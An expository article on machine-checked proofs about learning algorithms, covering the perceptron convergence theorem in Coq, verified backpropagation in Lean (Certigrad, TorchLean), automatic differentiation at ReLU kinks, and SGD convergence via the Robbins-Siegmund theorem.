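# Formal verification of machine learning code: proving that learning algorithms converge

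## What it means to verify a learning algorithm

Formally verifying machine learning code means trying to prove, with a computer checking every step, that a program which trains a model does what its mathematics requires. Most of the theorems concern convergence, meaning that the model's parameters reach a state with some desirable property if the program runs long enough. Optimisation theory has had paper proofs of such theorems for decades, but machine-checked proofs are much newer and cover far less.

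Training programs share a simple structure. They start from data, usually inputs paired with the right answers, and from a model, a function with adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an answer. In a neural network the parameters are mostly the weights on the connections between units. The loss is a number that depends on the parameters and the training data and measures how badly the model's answers fit. Training tries to make it small. The gradient of the loss collects its slopes with respect to all the parameters, so it points in the direction of steepest increase, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step the other way:

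w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t)

Here w_t is the parameters after t steps, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. The values w₀, w₁, w₂, … are called the iterates, and a convergence theorem is a claim about their behavior as t grows. Computing the full gradient at every step takes too long on large data sets, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data each time.

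### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and lately AI systems, state theorems in a formal language and write proofs that the machine can check. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) have all been used in work on learning algorithms. In Lean, a theorem is a type, which in programming is a description that an expression may or may not fit, and a proof is an expression that fits it. A small core program, the kernel, checks the fit. People rarely write these expressions by hand and instead use tactics, which are commands that build parts of a proof automatically. An accidental bug in a tactic does little harm because the kernel still checks the resulting proof. Mathlib, a library maintained by Lean's users, supplies the standard definitions and theorems, so users don't have to construct the real numbers themselves before proving something about gradients.

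Every proof relies on axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. Lean has three that ordinary mathematics uses. Users can add others, but anything follows from a false one. They can also write *sorry* in place of a missing part of a proof and continue with the rest. *Sorry* uses an axiom that, according to Lean's manual page *Axioms*, "can be used to prove anything". A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so a reader can quickly check whether a proof that looks finished has a gap.

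A checked proof therefore certifies that the formal statement follows from the definitions and the listed axioms, but not that the argument is a good one. The kernel accepts valid proofs even when they are clumsy, for example when their intermediate claims make them longer. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that this was true of 40% of the proofs in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

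The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that each let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Ramana Kumar with finding the other. The remedy is to run the same proof through several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this in November 2026 with a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

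Using more proof checkers doesn't help if the theorem is stated wrongly. Even the strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* assumes that the theorem is stated correctly, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) says that only human experts can judge whether a formal statement captures the intended meaning. Convergence theorems are quite prone to this problem because they carry many assumptions. Suppose a theorem assumed both a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl) and a gradient of bounded size everywhere. The sides of a bowl get steeper without limit, so no loss satisfies both conditions. The kernel would accept the theorem's proof even though the theorem applies to no loss.

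### Three kinds of work under one name

"Verification of machine learning" usually means checking a network that has already been trained. The verifier specifies a property, for instance that no change below a certain size in an image's pixels alters the network's answer, and a tool tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round of the field's yearly competition, in which the organisers ran all the tools on standard hardware and compared their speed and the size of problem they could handle. Such tools check a network regardless of how it got its parameters. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) found that the large majority of methods dealt with trained networks, and called training and data preparation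 "critical but often neglected".

Other researchers verify the training program. They check whether the gradient routine computes the gradient correctly and whether the training loop performs the update that the textbook specifies. *TorchLean* (2026) is a framework for this kind of work. It provides layers, optimisers and whole training loops inside Lean, with an interface in the style of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks. It runs, differentiates and verifies a network from one shared internal representation.

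A third group proves theorems about an idealised algorithm, a mathematical procedure that works with exact real numbers and need not exist as code. *ProofLoom* (2026), a system in which language-model agents turn published convergence proofs into Lean, must first build a formal model of the algorithm, including its updates, randomness, assumptions and target theorem. This step takes some judgment, because the same algorithm can be modelled in several ways, and it may become clear only late in the proof that the chosen model does not support the argument.

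Proofs that learning algorithms converge belong to the work on training programs and on idealised algorithms. They have an advantage over proofs about trained networks because part of the specification (the formal statement of what a program is supposed to do) already exists. In *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update*, Stewart, Merten and Bagnall (2017) asked when an image classifier counts as "correct", and whether that means its score on a test set, its performance in the real world or a proof about some well-specified distribution of inputs. For a training algorithm, the optimisation literature already has at least a candidate answer. A full result needs a proof that the algorithm converges and a proof that the code implements it, because code can faithfully implement a method that does not converge, and an implementation of a convergent method can have bugs.

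### The perceptron, from theorem to running program

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in 1957 as a model of the brain. It sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of numbers x with a label y, either +1 or −1, and the model's answer is the sign of w·x, the sum of the inputs weighted by the parameters w. (A constant offset, the bias, needs no separate treatment: one appends a coordinate with a fixed value to every x.) Training goes through the examples in turn. If w classifies an example correctly, nothing happens. If it does not, or if w·x is exactly zero, the update is

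w ← w + yx

and the program stops after a full pass without a mistake. *Perceptrons* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, derives this rule as SGD with step size 1 on a particular loss, max{0, −y(w·x)}, which is zero for a correct answer and has the gradient −yx for a wrong one.

The method converges if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w* classifies every example correctly. Let w* be scaled to length 1, and let the margin γ > 0 be a number such that y(w*·x) ≥ γ for every example. Let R be the length of the longest input. Then training from w = 0 makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many times it passes over the data. The proof compares a lower and an upper bound on the length of w after k mistakes.

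Each mistake adds yx to w, so w*·w grows by y(w*·x), which is at least γ. After k mistakes w*·w is at least kγ, and since w* has length 1, the length of w is at least kγ as well. For the other estimate, expand the square:

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖²

The middle term is zero or negative, because an update happens only when w misclassifies x. Each mistake therefore adds at most R² to the squared length, and after k mistakes ‖w‖² ≤ kR². Together the two estimates give k²γ² ≤ kR², so k ≤ (R/γ)².

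With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, and with γ = 0.01 it makes at most 10,000. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). It also limits the number of passes, since every pass except the last contains at least one mistake. The bound can be loose, as it is for a toy data set in the Notre Dame notes with two points, (1, 1) with label −1 and (2, 1) with label +1. Here R² = 5 and the best margin is 1/√13, so the bound is 65, but a run by hand makes 13 updates in eight passes, reaches w = (2, −3), and makes no mistakes on the ninth.

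The paper proof of the perceptron convergence theorem dates from the early 1960s. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, credit Albert Novikoff's 1962 paper with the first bound in terms of the margin. Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, wrote the algorithm in Coq and gave a machine-checked proof that it converges. They knew of no earlier machine-checked convergence proof for any learning procedure.

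Coq requires every function to terminate, but the perceptron runs forever on data that is not linearly separable. The usual solution is to add an argument called fuel, which here caps the number of passes. The main theorem has two parts. If the training set is linearly separable, the function returns the same w for every sufficiently large amount of fuel. And whenever the function returns a w, that w classifies the whole training set correctly. The second part is easy to prove because the program stops only after a pass with no mistakes. The first part requires the two estimates above and a step that pen-and-paper proofs skip. The proof depends on the number of mistakes, but the program returns only the final weights, so Murphy and colleagues wrote a second function that lists the misclassified examples and proved that it stops exactly when the original does. They used no axioms. A later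 extension to the averaged perceptron, which returns an average of all the weights reached during training, required one additional lemma about termination.

The main theorem asserts only that enough fuel exists. The number (R/γ)² appears only in the proof, as a ratio of two constants that reduces to (R/γ)² when training starts from zero. In *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025) proved the explicit bound in 208 lines. They wrote the perceptron as an ordinary loop in Isabelle and attached the two estimates to it as conditions that hold at every pass.

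Murphy and colleagues ran their program by extraction, which translates Coq functions into another language, in this case Haskell. They also built a hybrid in which an unverified C++ program searches for the weights with fast floating-point arithmetic, and a certifier extracted from Coq makes one pass over the data and either accepts the result or lists the examples that it misclassifies. The C++ search may have bugs or never stop, but the certifier rejects any wrong answer. They timed both versions on two real data sets: 150 irises with 4 measurements each, and 208 sonar recordings of rocks and metal cylinders with 60 features each.

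| | Irises | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Coq, plain extraction | 0.049 s | 95.4 h |
| Coq, optimised extraction | 0.027 s | 2.14 h |
| C++, exact fractions | 0.039 s | 6.56 h |
| C++, floating point | 0.021 s | 48.8 s |
| Coq certifier on the C++ result | 0.027 s | 0.295 s |

On the sonar data, the optimised Coq program ran three times as fast as the exact C++ program. The floating-point program was far faster than either, but rounding errors made it misclassify 2 of the 208 recordings. The certifier, which took a third of a second, looks like the better choice for anyone who needs a guarantee about the result but not about termination.

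### What the theorem leaves out

The perceptron theorem has the three parts of any convergence theorem: an algorithm, an assumption about the structure of the problem, and a conclusion. Most of what a user would still want to know concerns the assumption. Four points at the corners of a square, with equal labels at opposite corners, are not linearly separable, so the perceptron loops forever on them. Murphy and colleagues sketch how one might verify a test for separability but do not do so. A user also does not know the margin in advance, and so cannot predict the running time from the theorem without already having a good separator. Training on the sonar data took 275,227 passes, and if it started from zero, the theorem's bound implies that the margin was less than R/500.

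The extracted program also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem uses a finite amount of fuel. The program's Coq definition supplies zero fuel, and an instruction to the extraction tool replaces this with an infinite supply in Haskell. The optimised version also replaces Coq's fractions with Haskell's. These substitutions are sensible, and Murphy and colleagues justify them in prose, but the proof does not cover them. Finally, the theorem concerns only the training set, so the weights that separate 208 recordings may still misclassify the next one.

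### The links that a neural network would need

The proof above does not extend to neural networks with several layers, as Murphy and colleagues say themselves. It depends on a single fact, that every update moves w towards a fixed target w*. A multi-layer network has no such target in general. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a different point with exactly the same loss, so good solutions come in many copies, and a step towards one may lead away from another. Theorems about networks therefore follow quantities that are easier to control, above all the size of the gradient, and a result comparable to the perceptron's has to come together from several separate claims:

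1. The program computes the right gradient of the loss, or in the case of SGD an estimate that is right on average.
2. The gradient shrinks towards zero along the iterates, so that training approaches stationary points, where the gradient vanishes. Bryant and colleagues verified a theorem of this type for plain gradient descent, on the assumption that the gradient does not change too abruptly.
3. The iterates settle at one point. This does not follow from a vanishing gradient. On the loss e^(−w), gradient descent takes ever smaller steps and still pushes w to infinity.
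4. The point is a local minimum, where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point. A stationary point may also be a saddle, like the origin for the loss u² − v², and gradient descent that starts with v = 0 slides straight into it.
5. The program that actually runs, with its rounding and its specialised hardware, behaves like the algorithm in the theorem.

Each claim has its own assumptions, so the chain covers only losses that satisfy all of them. Even a complete chain would prove less than Murphy and colleagues did for the perceptron, which ends with no mistakes on the training data. A network at a local minimum of its loss can still get many training examples wrong, and ruling that out requires further assumptions, such as that the network is extremely wide.

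## Proving that the program computes the right gradient

Training programs get their gradients from automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in a program and combines the results. Libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX offer a version called reverse mode, or backpropagation.

Mistakes in a gradient routine are hard to spot because noisy data or a poor choice of model can also make training stall. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) makes this point and cites a bug report for Theano, a library then almost ten years old, about a model whose loss kept diverging midway through training. The developers had to run experiments and compare other systems before they agreed that the cause was probably a bug, and they had not found it when the paper appeared.

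### Reverse mode on a small graph

Take a model with two layers that share one weight w, with a bias b in the first layer. For input x, it outputs w(wx + b), and the loss is the squared difference between this output and the correct output y. Let w = 2, b = 1, x = 1 and y = 5. The program breaks the loss into single operations, which form a graph. It computes their values from the top of this table to the bottom, then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each value from the bottom to the top.

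| Operation | Value | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| p = w·x | 2 | 4 |
| h = p + b | 3 | 4 |
| a = w·h | 6 | 2 |
| e = a − y | 1 | 2 |
| L = e² | 1 | 1 |

The slope of L with respect to itself is 1. Squaring e has slope 2e = 2, so e gets 2, and the subtraction passes this unchanged to a. In the product a = w·h, h gets w·2 = 4 and w gets h·2 = 6. The addition passes 4 to both p and b, and p = w·x passes x·4 = 4 to w. The two contributions to w add up to 10, which is its slope, and the slope for b is 4. Differentiating the loss directly gives the same slope for w. With these values of b, x and y, the loss is (w² + w − 5)², and its slope at w = 2 is 2·1·5 = 10. A program that overwrote the first contribution to w instead of adding the second to it would return 4 for w.

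Training uses a backward sweep because a single sweep gives the slopes for all parameters. *Provably Correct, Asymptotically Efficient, Higher-Order Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation*, by Krawiec, Peyton-Jones and colleagues, presents an implementation whose running time is proportional to that of the original program, with a pen-and-paper proof that it is correct.

To state correctness in general, let a graph compute a function G with n inputs and m outputs. Its derivative at x, written DG(x), is the m × n matrix that turns a small change in the inputs into the resulting change in the outputs. Backpropagation starts from a list ȳ of m numbers, the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs, and should return

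backprop(G, x, ȳ) = DG(x)ᵀ ȳ

The transposed matrix DG(x)ᵀ is the adjoint of the derivative, which means that ⟨DG(x)u, ȳ⟩ = ⟨u, DG(x)ᵀȳ⟩ for every u and ȳ. The brackets mean that two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added. If the only output is the loss, ȳ is 1 and DG(x)ᵀȳ is the gradient. In the example, if w rises at rate 1 while b stays fixed, then p and h rise at rate 1, a at rate 3 + 2 = 5, and L at rate 10, so the left side of the equation is 10. The right side is (1, 0)·(10, 4), which is also 10.

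### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues wrote the training system Certigrad in an early version of Lean, together with a proof about its gradients. They used the proof to find bugs. In their introductory example, a program wrongly computes the slope of log(1 + eˣ) as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean works out the true slope and leaves the user to prove that 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). This equation is false, and its right-hand side is the formula the program needed.

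The system handles stochastic computation graphs, in which some nodes draw random numbers. The loss is the average, over all possible draws, of the sum of the graph's final nodes. Write g for the graph, θ for its parameter, X for the values at its nodes and E for the average. The main theorem is

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇_θ E[cost(g, X)]

The sampled gradient is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average, though any one draw may be wrong. The usual convergence proofs for SGD assume this.

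The equation takes some work because the parameter can change how likely each draw is. Suppose X is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is X². The average cost is θ² + 1, with slope 2θ, but θ does not appear in the formula X². One method multiplies the cost by X − θ, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density. Another draws Z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and sets X = θ + Z, so the cost becomes (θ + Z)², with slope 2(θ + Z). Both give 2θ on average, but at θ = 1 the first has variance 30 and the second has variance 4. Certigrad can rewrite a graph to use the second method, and Selsam and colleagues proved that the rewriting is sound.

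The theorem has four preconditions:

- Every node has a unique identifier and every final node is a single number.
- Certain nodes, which depend on the graph's structure, are differentiable whatever the random draws.
- All the integrals in the statement exist.
- The gradient may move inside those integrals.

Selsam and colleagues discovered the first two preconditions when the proof failed without them. They found the last two much later, when they repaired their axioms. To save time, they had at first left out integrability conditions, which made the axioms unsound, and they had completed the main proof using those axioms. The program needed no change after the repair, though the proof had earlier exposed two bugs in its faster version.

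They tested Certigrad on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a random code and reconstructs the input from it. An automatic proof procedure first confirmed that this model satisfied the preconditions. They then trained it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using two processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, and each pass over the data took 7% longer. The proof adds no running time, and the program spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which Certigrad does by calling Eigen, an optimised C++ library.

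Certigrad assumes that Eigen is correct and treats sampling from a normal distribution as a primitive operation. It also takes the basic properties of real numbers, integrals and gradients as axioms instead of proving them. Such axioms are easy to get wrong. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 without requiring x to be nonzero is enough to prove 0 = 1. The program that runs also uses floating-point numbers instead of real numbers, which Selsam and colleagues concede "technically invalidates the specification".

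### A theorem for every graph

*TorchLean* needs fewer assumptions because Mathlib now includes a definition of the derivative and proofs of its rules. *TorchLean*'s theorem covers any graph in which the array shapes match and each node uses only earlier nodes. If every node's derivative rule is correct, backpropagation through the whole graph returns DG(x)ᵀȳ.

The proof has two stages. The first proves, by induction over the nodes, that the two bracketed products above are equal. It relies only on the facts that each node satisfies the equation by itself and that the program adds up the contributions when a value is used several times, so it needs no calculus. The second stage flattens all arrays into ordinary vectors of real numbers and shows that each node's rule agrees with Mathlib's derivative. Anyone who adds an operator only has to prove a lemma about that operator, and the theorem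 then holds for every graph that uses it.

How much of a real network this covers depends on which operators are included. The table combines the paper's list of operators with TorchLean's *Autograd Proof Coverage*, which also lists the remaining work.

| Status | Operators and networks |
|---|---|
| Proved at every input | addition, matrix multiplication, convolution, exp, tanh, sigmoid, softmax, layer normalisation, squared error, cross-entropy, attention without a mask |
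| Proved under a condition | ReLU and absolute value (input not 0), logarithm, 1/x and square root (away from 0), maximum and minimum (no ties) |
| Not proved | pooling, causal attention, complete GPT-style networks, recurrent networks over whole sequences, GPU code |

The theorem's most important gap is causal attention, which keeps a language model from using later words to predict earlier ones. The theorem therefore does not cover GPT-style models as a whole, although it covers many of their parts.

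*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book with its own Lean development, covers networks up to a complete vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image. It proves 48 theorems about backward passes, with no axioms beyond Lean's usual three. It also shows how a theorem about derivatives can be true but uninformative. Mathlib gives every function a derivative at every point and, by convention, sets it to 0 where no true derivative exists. The book defines the backward pass of ReLU as Mathlib's derivative, so the unrestricted theorem that the two agree is true by definition and gives no information about ReLU at 0. The substantive theorem assumes that no input is exactly 0. TorchLean avoids this problem by using Mathlib's stronger statement that a function *has* a given derivative at a point.

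### Wrong answers at kinks

ReLU, the function max(x, 0), is one of the commonest operations in neural networks. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and at zero it has a kink and no slope at all. TensorFlow and PyTorch return 0 there. This looks harmless, but it can produce wrong answers for functions that have no kink. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, discuss the program

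relu(x) − relu(−x)

which computes x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, automatic differentiation adds the two ReLU slopes, both 0, and returns 0.

Choosing a different slope for ReLU at zero does not solve the problem. If the slope is c, automatic differentiation gives 2c for the program above, which is correct only when c = ½. But relu(relu(x)) − relu(−x) also computes x, and its derivative at zero comes out as c² + c, which is ¾ instead of 1 when c = ½. Automatic differentiation works on the formula, so two formulas for the same function can give different derivatives.

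Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) show in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* that the usual defence, that kinks are rare, fails as it stands. Kinks form a set of measure zero, so a point picked at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of hitting one. But when two functions are composed, the first can send every input to a kink of the second. For example, let f(x) = ½ for all x, and let g(y) = relu(y − ½) + ½. The composition g(f(x)) is constant and therefore smooth, yet for every x the chain rule requires the slope of g at ½, where g has none. The paper also constructs functions for which no choice of values at the kinks makes the chain rule hold even at almost every point.

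Lee, Yu and colleagues solve this problem by restricting the functions. The input space must split into finitely or countably many pieces, with a formula for the function on each. These formulas, and the functions that mark the boundaries, must be analytic, meaning that near each point they equal their Taylor series. Practically every operation in the libraries qualifies, and so does every composition of such operations. Differentiating the formula on each piece gives what they call an intensional derivative, which always obeys the chain rule. For relu(x) − relu(−x), the pieces are x > 0, x < 0 and the single point 0. The formula is x on the first two and the constant 0 on the third, which gives the right value at 0 but a slope of 0 instead of 1. They proved that automatic differentiation always computes an intensional derivative, and that this equals the true derivative at almost every point.

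The theorem requires each basic operation to come with an intensional derivative. The libraries break this rule for the square root by returning infinity as its slope at 0. The expression √(x·0) is always 0, but its computed slope at every x is 0 times infinity, which is undefined.

Correctness at almost every point is also not quite what a convergence proof needs. Training follows a path, and a path can run along a kink for a long time, since the whole path has measure zero too. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, deal with this by changing what counts as a gradient. A conservative field for a loss L assigns to each point w a set D(w) of vectors, subject to some technical conditions, such that along every reasonable path w(t)

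d/dt L(w(t)) = ⟨v, w′(t)⟩ for every v in D(w(t))

at almost every time t. Equivalently, the total change that the field predicts around any closed loop is zero. For the function x, one may take D(x) = {1} everywhere except at 0 and D(0) = {0, 1}. A path that crosses 0 spends only an instant there, and a path that rests there has speed zero, so the wrong slope never affects the total.

If the parameters move continuously in the direction −v, the equation shows that the loss changes at the rate −‖v‖², so it falls as long as v is not zero. A proof about training can use this property. Bolte and Pauwels proved that automatic differentiation yields conservative fields for a broad class of functions that includes the usual ReLU networks, and that every conservative field equals the ordinary gradient at almost every point. The class excludes the square root at 0, where the slope is unbounded.

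With this weaker notion of gradient, some weighted average of the vectors in D(w) is zero at a local minimum, but D(w) can also contain zero at a point that is nowhere near a minimum. For example, gradient descent on relu(x) − relu(−x) starting at 0 gets a gradient of 0 and never moves, even though the loss decreases steadily to the left. Both repairs also rest on paper proofs. *TorchLean* sets a rule for ReLU at zero so that programs can run, but leaves open whether that rule gives a valid generalised derivative.

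### Why "almost every point" can mean no machine number

A computer stores each parameter as one of finitely many numbers, about 2³² in the common 32-bit format. A finite set has measure zero, so a theorem that the gradient is correct at almost every real number still allows it to be wrong at every number the computer can represent.

Lee, Park and Aiken construct a program of this kind. Let N be the count of machine numbers and k any constant. For each machine number c, the program adds the term

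kx + (1/N − k)(relu(x − c) − relu(c − x))

The difference of the two ReLUs is x − c, so each term has slope 1/N and the sum has slope 1. At every machine number, however, exactly one term is at its kink, and automatic differentiation returns k for that term instead of 1/N. It therefore computes 1 + k − 1/N as the slope of the sum, and the programmer can make the error as large as they like by choosing k.

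Nobody writes networks like this, and Lee, Park and Aiken proved that the error cannot occur when every unit has its own bias. Suppose a ReLU unit is exactly at its kink, where its slope changes from 0 to 1, and the network's output still has a derivative there. A small change in the bias moves the unit through the kink, so the output can have a derivative only if its derivative with respect to that unit's value is zero. Backpropagation then multiplies the arbitrary slope it uses at the kink by zero, so the choice of slope does not affect the gradient.

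The remaining cases are parameter settings at which the network has no derivative. For a given input, they make up at most n/N of all settings, where n is the total number of kinks in the network's units. With a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, this bound is about 0.02%. At these points, automatic differentiation still returns a limit of gradients from nearby points, provided that the slope of ReLU at zero is set to 0 or 1.

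A 16-bit format has only 65,536 numbers, so for a million ReLUs the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Convolution layers usually share one bias among many outputs, so the cleanest result does not cover them. The bound also counts all parameter settings equally, whereas training starts from particular ones. Programmers often initialize biases to exactly 0, in which case a blank image puts every unit in the first layer on its kink.

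Rounding could also push a ReLU unit's input across zero, switching the unit's slope between 0 and 1. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* reports a test for this that compared 32-bit with 64-bit arithmetic in a small network trained on MNIST. Both gave the same slope for all 29.5 million ReLU inputs tested.

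## Proving that the gradient goes to zero

The gradient describes the loss at one point, but a training step has some length, and the slope changes along the way. If it changes fast enough, a step in exactly the right direction can raise the loss. Convergence proofs therefore assume a limit on how fast the gradient changes. The customary letter for this limit is L, so from here on f stands for the loss. The function f is L-smooth if

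‖∇f(u) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ L‖u − w‖ for all u and w

In words, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For a loss with continuous second derivatives, this means the curvature in every direction lies between −L and L.

### The descent inequality

Suppose the parameters move in a straight line from w to w + d. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from ∇f(w) by at most Lt‖d‖, so the slope along the line is at most ⟨∇f(w), d⟩ + Lt‖d‖². Adding up the slope from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

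f(w + d) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), d⟩ + (L/2)‖d‖²

This is the descent lemma, and nearly every proof in the field begins with it, including those that Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, works out in full. A gradient step has d = −η∇f(w), which turns the lemma into

f(w − η∇f(w)) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(w)‖²

If η ≤ 1/L, the bracket is at least ½, so the step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f(w)‖². Any η below 2/L still guarantees some decrease. The loss f(w) = 5w² shows that this limit cannot be raised. Here L = 10, and each step multiplies w by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 0.2, it alternates between w and −w forever, and with any larger η it diverges.

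Now let f* be a number below which the loss never falls, and write f₀ for the loss at the start. The decreases over K steps cannot add up to more than f₀ − f*, so

(η/2)(‖∇f(w₀)‖² + … + ‖∇f(w_{K−1})‖²) ≤ f₀ − f*

The smallest of these K squared gradients is at most their average. Therefore

min ‖∇f(w_k)‖² ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηK)

If L = 10, η = 0.1, f₀ − f* = 5 and K = 1000, the bound on the squared gradient length is 10/100 = 0.1, so at least one of the first thousand iterates has a gradient no longer than √0.1, or about 0.32. Guaranteeing a length of at most 0.01 takes a million steps, because the bound on the length shrinks as 1/√K. With a constant step size, the sum of the squared lengths also stays below the same limit however long training runs, so the gradient tends to zero.

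This argument does not require the loss to be convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss can have any number of valleys and saddle points, and it does not need to have a minimum, because f* only has to be a lower bound. Squared error and cross-entropy are never negative, so f* = 0 works for both.

The conclusion is weak because a small gradient can mean only that the slope is gentle, even a long way from any minimum. For example, the shallow bowl f(w) = 0.005w² easily satisfies the smoothness condition with L = 10. If training starts at w = √1000, about 31.6, the loss is 5 and the squared gradient is already 0.1, so the guarantee for a thousand steps holds before the first step.

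Convexity buys a stronger conclusion. If f is convex with a minimum at w*, and η ≤ 1/L, then Weissmann's notes give

f(w_K) − f* ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2ηK)

where f* is now the minimum value. This bounds the loss itself, at the last iterate instead of the best one. For the shallow bowl the bound is 5 after a thousand steps, which is no better than the starting loss, but it falls to 0.5 after ten thousand. If the loss is strongly convex, the distance to the minimum shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. Most of the machine-checked theorems below concern convex losses, which the losses of multi-layer networks generally are not.

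### Gradients from random samples

In SGD an estimate g_k takes the place of the gradient, and the step size, here α_k, often changes as training proceeds:

w_{k+1} = w_k − α_k g_k

A proof needs two assumptions about the gradient estimate g_k. The first is that g_k is unbiased, like Certigrad's gradients, which means that its average, given the run up to step k, equals ∇f(w_k). The second limits the noise, g_k − ∇f(w_k). In its simplest form, the mean squared length of the noise never exceeds a constant c.

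That form fails even for ordinary linear regression. For example, suppose the model wx is fitted to two data points with inputs 1 and 0, and the correct answer is 0 for both. The average loss is w²/2, with gradient w. Sampling one point gives a gradient of 2w or 0, so the noise is w or −w, which grows without limit as w does. Weissmann instead allows the mean squared noise to grow with the loss, up to c(1 + f(w) − f*). The regression example satisfies this with c = 2. The ABC condition is weaker still, and also lets the noise grow with the squared gradient. Even so, Patel, Zhang and Tian argue in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the assumptions in SGD theory are often too restrictive for real non-convex problems and mostly ignore the complicated noise found in practice.

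To see what the noise does, put the SGD step into the descent lemma and average over the sample. The noise averages out of the linear term, but it stays in the quadratic one. Let E_k be the average given the run up to step k, and let a_k = cLα_k²/2. Then

E_k[f(w_{k+1}) − f*] ≤ (1 + a_k)(f(w_k) − f*) + a_k − α_k(1 − Lα_k/2)‖∇f(w_k)‖²

The last term is the progress from following the gradient, and the terms with a_k are the damage from noise. A single step can raise the loss, and near a stationary point even the average step can. But the progress is roughly proportional to α_k and the damage to α_k², so smaller steps shift the balance towards progress. This is the reason for the two classical conditions on the step sizes, named after Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who introduced the method in 1951:

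Σα_k = ∞ and Σα_k² < ∞

Training can stall too early without the condition on the left. On the loss w²/2 with exact gradients, each step multiplies w by 1 − α_k. If α_k = 1/(k + 2)² for k = 0, 1, 2, …, the product of these factors is ½, so w never gets more than halfway to the minimum. The condition on the right keeps the total effect of noise finite. Step sizes of 1/(k + 1) satisfy both conditions, and their squares add up to π²/6. Constant steps and steps of 1/√(k + 1) violate the condition on the right.

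### The Robbins-Siegmund theorem

The inequality for SGD concerns averages, while a user has a single run. Robbins and David Siegmund proved the theorem that connects the two in 1971. Let Z_k, A_k, B_k and C_k be non-negative random quantities whose values are known by step k. Suppose that ΣA_k and ΣB_k are finite with probability one, and that

E_k[Z_{k+1}] ≤ (1 + A_k)Z_k + B_k − C_k

Then, with probability one, Z_k tends to a finite limit and ΣC_k is finite.

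Weissmann's proof reduces this to a theorem about gambling. The factors 1 + A_k are a minor nuisance. Their product stays finite, so one can divide it out, and it does no harm to set A_k = 0. Now define

M_k = Z_k − (B₀ + … + B_{k−1}) + (C₀ + … + C_{k−1})

The expected next value of M_k is never above its current value, as with a gambler's capital in a fair or losing game. Such a sequence is called a supermartingale, and Joseph Doob's convergence theorem implies that it converges to a finite limit if it cannot fall below some fixed level.

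However, M_k might fall below any fixed level, because the sum of the B's is finite in every run but may have no single bound for all runs. The proof therefore ends the game once the sum passes some number m, and Doob's theorem applies to this shortened game for every m. Since every run has a finite sum, its game never ends early if m is large enough, so M_k converges. Because the B's have a finite sum and Z_k is never negative, the sum of the C's cannot grow without limit. It therefore converges, and so does Z_k.

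For SGD, let Z_k be f(w_k) − f*, let A_k and B_k both be a_k, and let C_k be the progress term. The condition on the squared step sizes makes Σa_k finite. The theorem then shows that, with probability one, the loss settles at some finite value and

Σα_k‖∇f(w_k)‖² < ∞

If the gradient's norm stayed above some δ > 0 from a certain step onwards, this sum would be at least δ² times the sum of the remaining step sizes, which is infinite. So the gradient must get arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. As with exact gradients, the loss need not be convex.

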